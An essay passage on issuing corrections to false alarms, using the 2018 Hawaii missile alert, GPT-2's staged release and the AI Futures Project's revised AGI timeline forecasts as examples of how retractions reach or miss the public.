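Correcting a false alarm quickly matters most when people are acting on it. On 13 January 2018, an emergency alert told people across Hawaii that a missile was on its way. Officials said on Twitter about 13 minutes later that there was no missile, but they did not send a correction to the phones that had received the alert until 38 minutes after it went out. People who missed the Twitter post may have spent about 25 more minutes expecting to die. Mackie notes that some people had lingering symptoms of traumatic stress.

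A correction should go to everyone who received the warning, by the same route. An expert who warned a minister in private should write to the minister again, and one who gave an interview should contact the journalist. Adding a note to the original article or post also helps, since people will keep finding it.

The expert should also say exactly what changed. People would have learned from a clearer retraction of Marsden's asteroid alert that the mistake was a missing calculation, not missing photographs. Experts may fear, as Hansen did, that opponents will use a small correction to discredit everything else. But opponents can do more damage with an error they discover themselves, especially if the expert already knew about it.

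### GPT-2 and the moving date of "AI 2027"

People sometimes cite GPT-2 as proof that AI experts raise false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI announced this language model but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. Headlines described the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

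OpenAI had warned of misuse rather than extinction, and had presented the delay as an experiment. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on accusations of crying wolf, recalls no case of AI safety people doing so over an earlier GPT model. It also questions the assumption that even one warning that didn't come true would be shameful.

The November announcement was a reasonable correction. OpenAI published it where it had published the warning, and gave its reasons. But many people who had seen the February headlines never heard about the correction, so as far as they know, the warning still stands. Nine months without obvious misuse also did not show that the caution had been unnecessary, because the public did not have the full model for most of that time.

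The AI Futures Project has repeatedly corrected its forecasts. When it published "AI 2027", Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually everything, was 2028. By January 2026 it had moved to December 2030. Newspapers reported that a leading expert had pushed back his timeline for the destruction of humanity. Several compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the median in the new one, which made the change look bigger than it was.

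The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected the reports, listed the writers' past estimates back to 2018, and acknowledged that they had not displayed their earlier median forecasts prominently. The writers also added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword, where new readers would see it. Still, a project that puts a year in its title can expect people to treat that year as its prediction.

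The forecasts then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they now expected AI to replace human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

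That post does most of what a correction should. It gives the main reason for the revision, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and it appeared five days after METR published that finding. It also admits that, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of so much acceleration from AI by November had been less than 4%, and it suggests reasons for the failure. But the post was rushed out, with a warning that it might contain modelling errors. It also relies heavily on METR's study, which outsiders cannot fully check.

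Forecasters who respond to evidence should sometimes revise their estimates in both directions, so the reversal is not a sign of bad faith. But the estimate moved by about three years and back within two years, which shows that the evidence only loosely constrains the date. A range would have told the public more than any single year did. An official who read in January that the danger had receded and shelved a plan as a result would also need to hear about the November change, which the forecasters announced on their blog.
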